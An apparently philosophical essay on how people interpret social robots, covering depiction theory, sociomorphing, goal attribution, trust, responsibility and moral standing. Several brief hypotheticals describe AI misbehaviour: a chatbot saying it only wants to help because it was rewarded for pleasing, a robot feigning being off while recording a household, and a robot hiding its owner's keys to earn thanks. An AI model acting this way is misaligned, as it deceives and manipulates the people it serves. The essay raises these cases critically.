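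In *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, Clark and Fischer (2022) compare robots with hand puppets and ventriloquists' dummies. They think people deal with three scenes at once. For example, someone watching a ventriloquist sees a painted wooden figure, takes it to depict a cheeky boy, and imagines the boy insulting the man beside him. The woman at the door sees plastic and motors, takes them to depict a helpful housemate, and goes along with the pretence that the housemate is bringing her keys. This explains how she can thank the robot without being confused about what it is.

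But some of what happens in the hallway is real. The woman now has keys in her hand, which an imaginary housemate couldn't have given her. Critics of Clark and Fischer have also argued that people often treat the robot itself as an agent, or as belonging to a separate category of beings, rather than as a picture of someone else. Some of the evidence in *A comparison of naturalist and antinaturalist explanations* supports them. One child said of the humanoid robot Robovie, "He's like, he's half living, half not." Some children who thought that another robot, Cog, was alive still thought so after researchers had shown them how it worked and let them control it. When Cog failed to move, they might say it was tired. A child playing with a puppet may say the same, but she doesn't usually still believe it after working the puppet herself.

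Seibt and colleagues suggest that people can treat a robot as social without imagining it as human, which they call "sociomorphing". Similarly, a shepherd relies on her dog to follow her signals but doesn't suppose that it thinks about sheep as she does. If the robot waits for the woman to pass in a narrow hall, she can take its waiting into account without imagining a polite person inside it.

The proposal leaves unclear whether people who sociomorph a robot are always right about its social capacities. Bisconti quotes Seibt and colleagues as saying that people "attribute" social capacities to robots. *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) quotes them as defining sociomorphing as "the perception of actual non-human social capacities". Only the second wording implies that people are always right, because they can attribute a capacity that a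 robot lacks but can't perceive it. We therefore need an independent way to decide which social capacities a robot has. Giving way to people isn't enough to show that a machine is social, since lift doors do that too and hardly anyone would call them social.

### The robot with the keys

When the robot brings the woman her keys, each position allows us to say something different about it:

| Position | What we may say |
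|---|---|
| Fuchs | It behaves as if it wanted to help her, but it wants nothing. |
| Dennett | It wants her to have the keys and believes that she needs them. |
| Papagni and Koeszegi | We can treat it as wanting to help, provided we know that it is a machine. |
| Searle and Haugeland | Its makers and owner want it to help her. |
| Schmetkamp | It has a perspective from which she needs her keys, and we can imagine that perspective. |
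| Clark and Fischer | The character it depicts wants to help her. |
| Seibt and colleagues | It is helping her in a way that is social but not human. |

People who hold these views could agree about everything the robot will do next. Most could also accept that the goal of getting the keys to her organises its movements, even if they wouldn't call this an intention. It is right to attribute a goal to the robot in this sense if it finds other ways to reach the same end when something gets in its way, stops when it succeeds, and does both in situations nobody prepared it for.

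To intend to communicate, the robot would also have to choose what to say or show according to what it expected her to understand. We could test this by letting it see that she had already noticed the keys. If it still announced where they were, it would probably not be trying to tell her anything. On Grice's account, it should also make a difference to the robot whether she realises that it is showing her the keys, not only whether she sees them.

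To attribute a felt purpose to the robot, we need a reason to think it has experience. None of these tests provides one, because a robot could pass them all without feeling anything.

### Prediction and trust

Attributing a goal to a machine is useful when it helps us predict what the machine will do in new situations, but people easily attribute too much. After an accident involving one of Uber's self-driving cars, some people were surprised that the car "didn't know" pedestrians might cross the road where there was no crossing. We can reasonably say that such a car is trying to reach its destination, but it doesn't follow that it knows what any human driver knows. When a machine's behaviour stops making sense, it is usually better to return to the design stance. If a robot keeps driving into a wall, its owner should check its sensors before looking for a goal that would explain the behaviour.

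We need more than a machine's own statements as evidence of its aims. When a person says she will be at the station by six, her statement is evidence of what she intends, partly because she is deciding to go as she speaks and will normally try to keep her word. A chatbot may write "I only want to help you" because people often write such things, or because its developers rewarded it for doing so. Before relying on the statement, we should look at what the chatbot does when helping a user conflicts with pleasing them. If it helps every time, that is evidence that it has the goal of helping, but not that it feels anything.

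Fuchs thinks that machines should identify themselves as machines and avoid phrases such as "I care" and "I'm sad", particularly with children and with old people who can no longer distinguish real feelings from simulated ones. Papagni and Koeszegi leave open whether machines should use such language. The philosopher John Danaher distinguishes two kinds of deception. A robot that says it is glad to help may suggest a feeling it lacks, while a robot that seems to be switched off but is recording the household conceals an ability it has. Danaher considers the second kind more dangerous. An owner who knows that the robot isn't glad may still not know that it is recording her.

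### Responsibility and moral regard

Attributing a goal to a robot doesn't excuse the people behind it. A dog that digs up the neighbour's roses has a goal, but its owner still has to pay for them. Clark and Fischer say that people recognise a robot's designers, makers and owners as the authorities responsible for it. If the robot hides its owner's keys in order to be thanked, she can reasonably complain to the manufacturer, even if nobody there intended the hiding, because the company should have tested what the robot would do for thanks. Someone who thinks that a robot can have no aims except its makers' may wrongly conclude that nobody is to blame for a harm no maker intended.

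Whether we owe the robot anything is a different question. As *Social Robots and Society* explains, philosophers disagree about whether social robots can be moral patients, beings that we can wrong. Having a goal doesn't seem to be enough. If the woman takes the keys from the robot and sends it back to its dock, she stops it from reaching its goal, but it is hard to see how this wrongs the robot if nothing matters to it.

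Quick (2022), in *Empathizing and Sympathizing With Robots*, argues that when we empathise with a robot, we already treat it as a being with experience, and so as having at least "minimal" moral standing. This plausibly describes how we treat the robot, but we can treat something as having moral standing that it lacks. Quick accepts that we may sympathise with a robot because it appears to suffer, without judging that it does.

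We may have reasons to treat robots well even if they feel nothing. Kant held that a man who shoots his dog because it is too old to work does not wrong the dog but damages his own humanity. Kate Darling has applied this argument to robots. Schmetkamp objects that the evidence doesn't clearly show that people who fail to empathise with others become brutal. She thinks we should empathise with robots because we increasingly share our surroundings with them, and because how we treat them is part of how we understand ourselves. Her argument gives us a reason to think about our habits, but not to put a robot's interests before a person's.

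People become attached to robots. *A comparison of naturalist and antinaturalist explanations* describes how Darling and Hannes Gassert gave groups of people robot dinosaurs called Pleo to play with for an hour, then asked them to attack the dinosaurs with an axe. Everyone refused. When Darling threatened to have all the dinosaurs smashed unless someone hit one, one person did, after a long hesitation.

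Refusing to hit a toy has few consequences, but people may also refuse military orders that would damage a robot, even if refusing endangers them and others. Soldiers have held funerals, with a salute, for Packbot, a remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot. Packbot has no goals of its own even in the weakest sense, so the soldiers' attachment can't be a reliable sign that a robot has intentions or feelings. An officer who has to risk either a Packbot or a soldier should risk the Packbot, even if the unit has grown fond of it.
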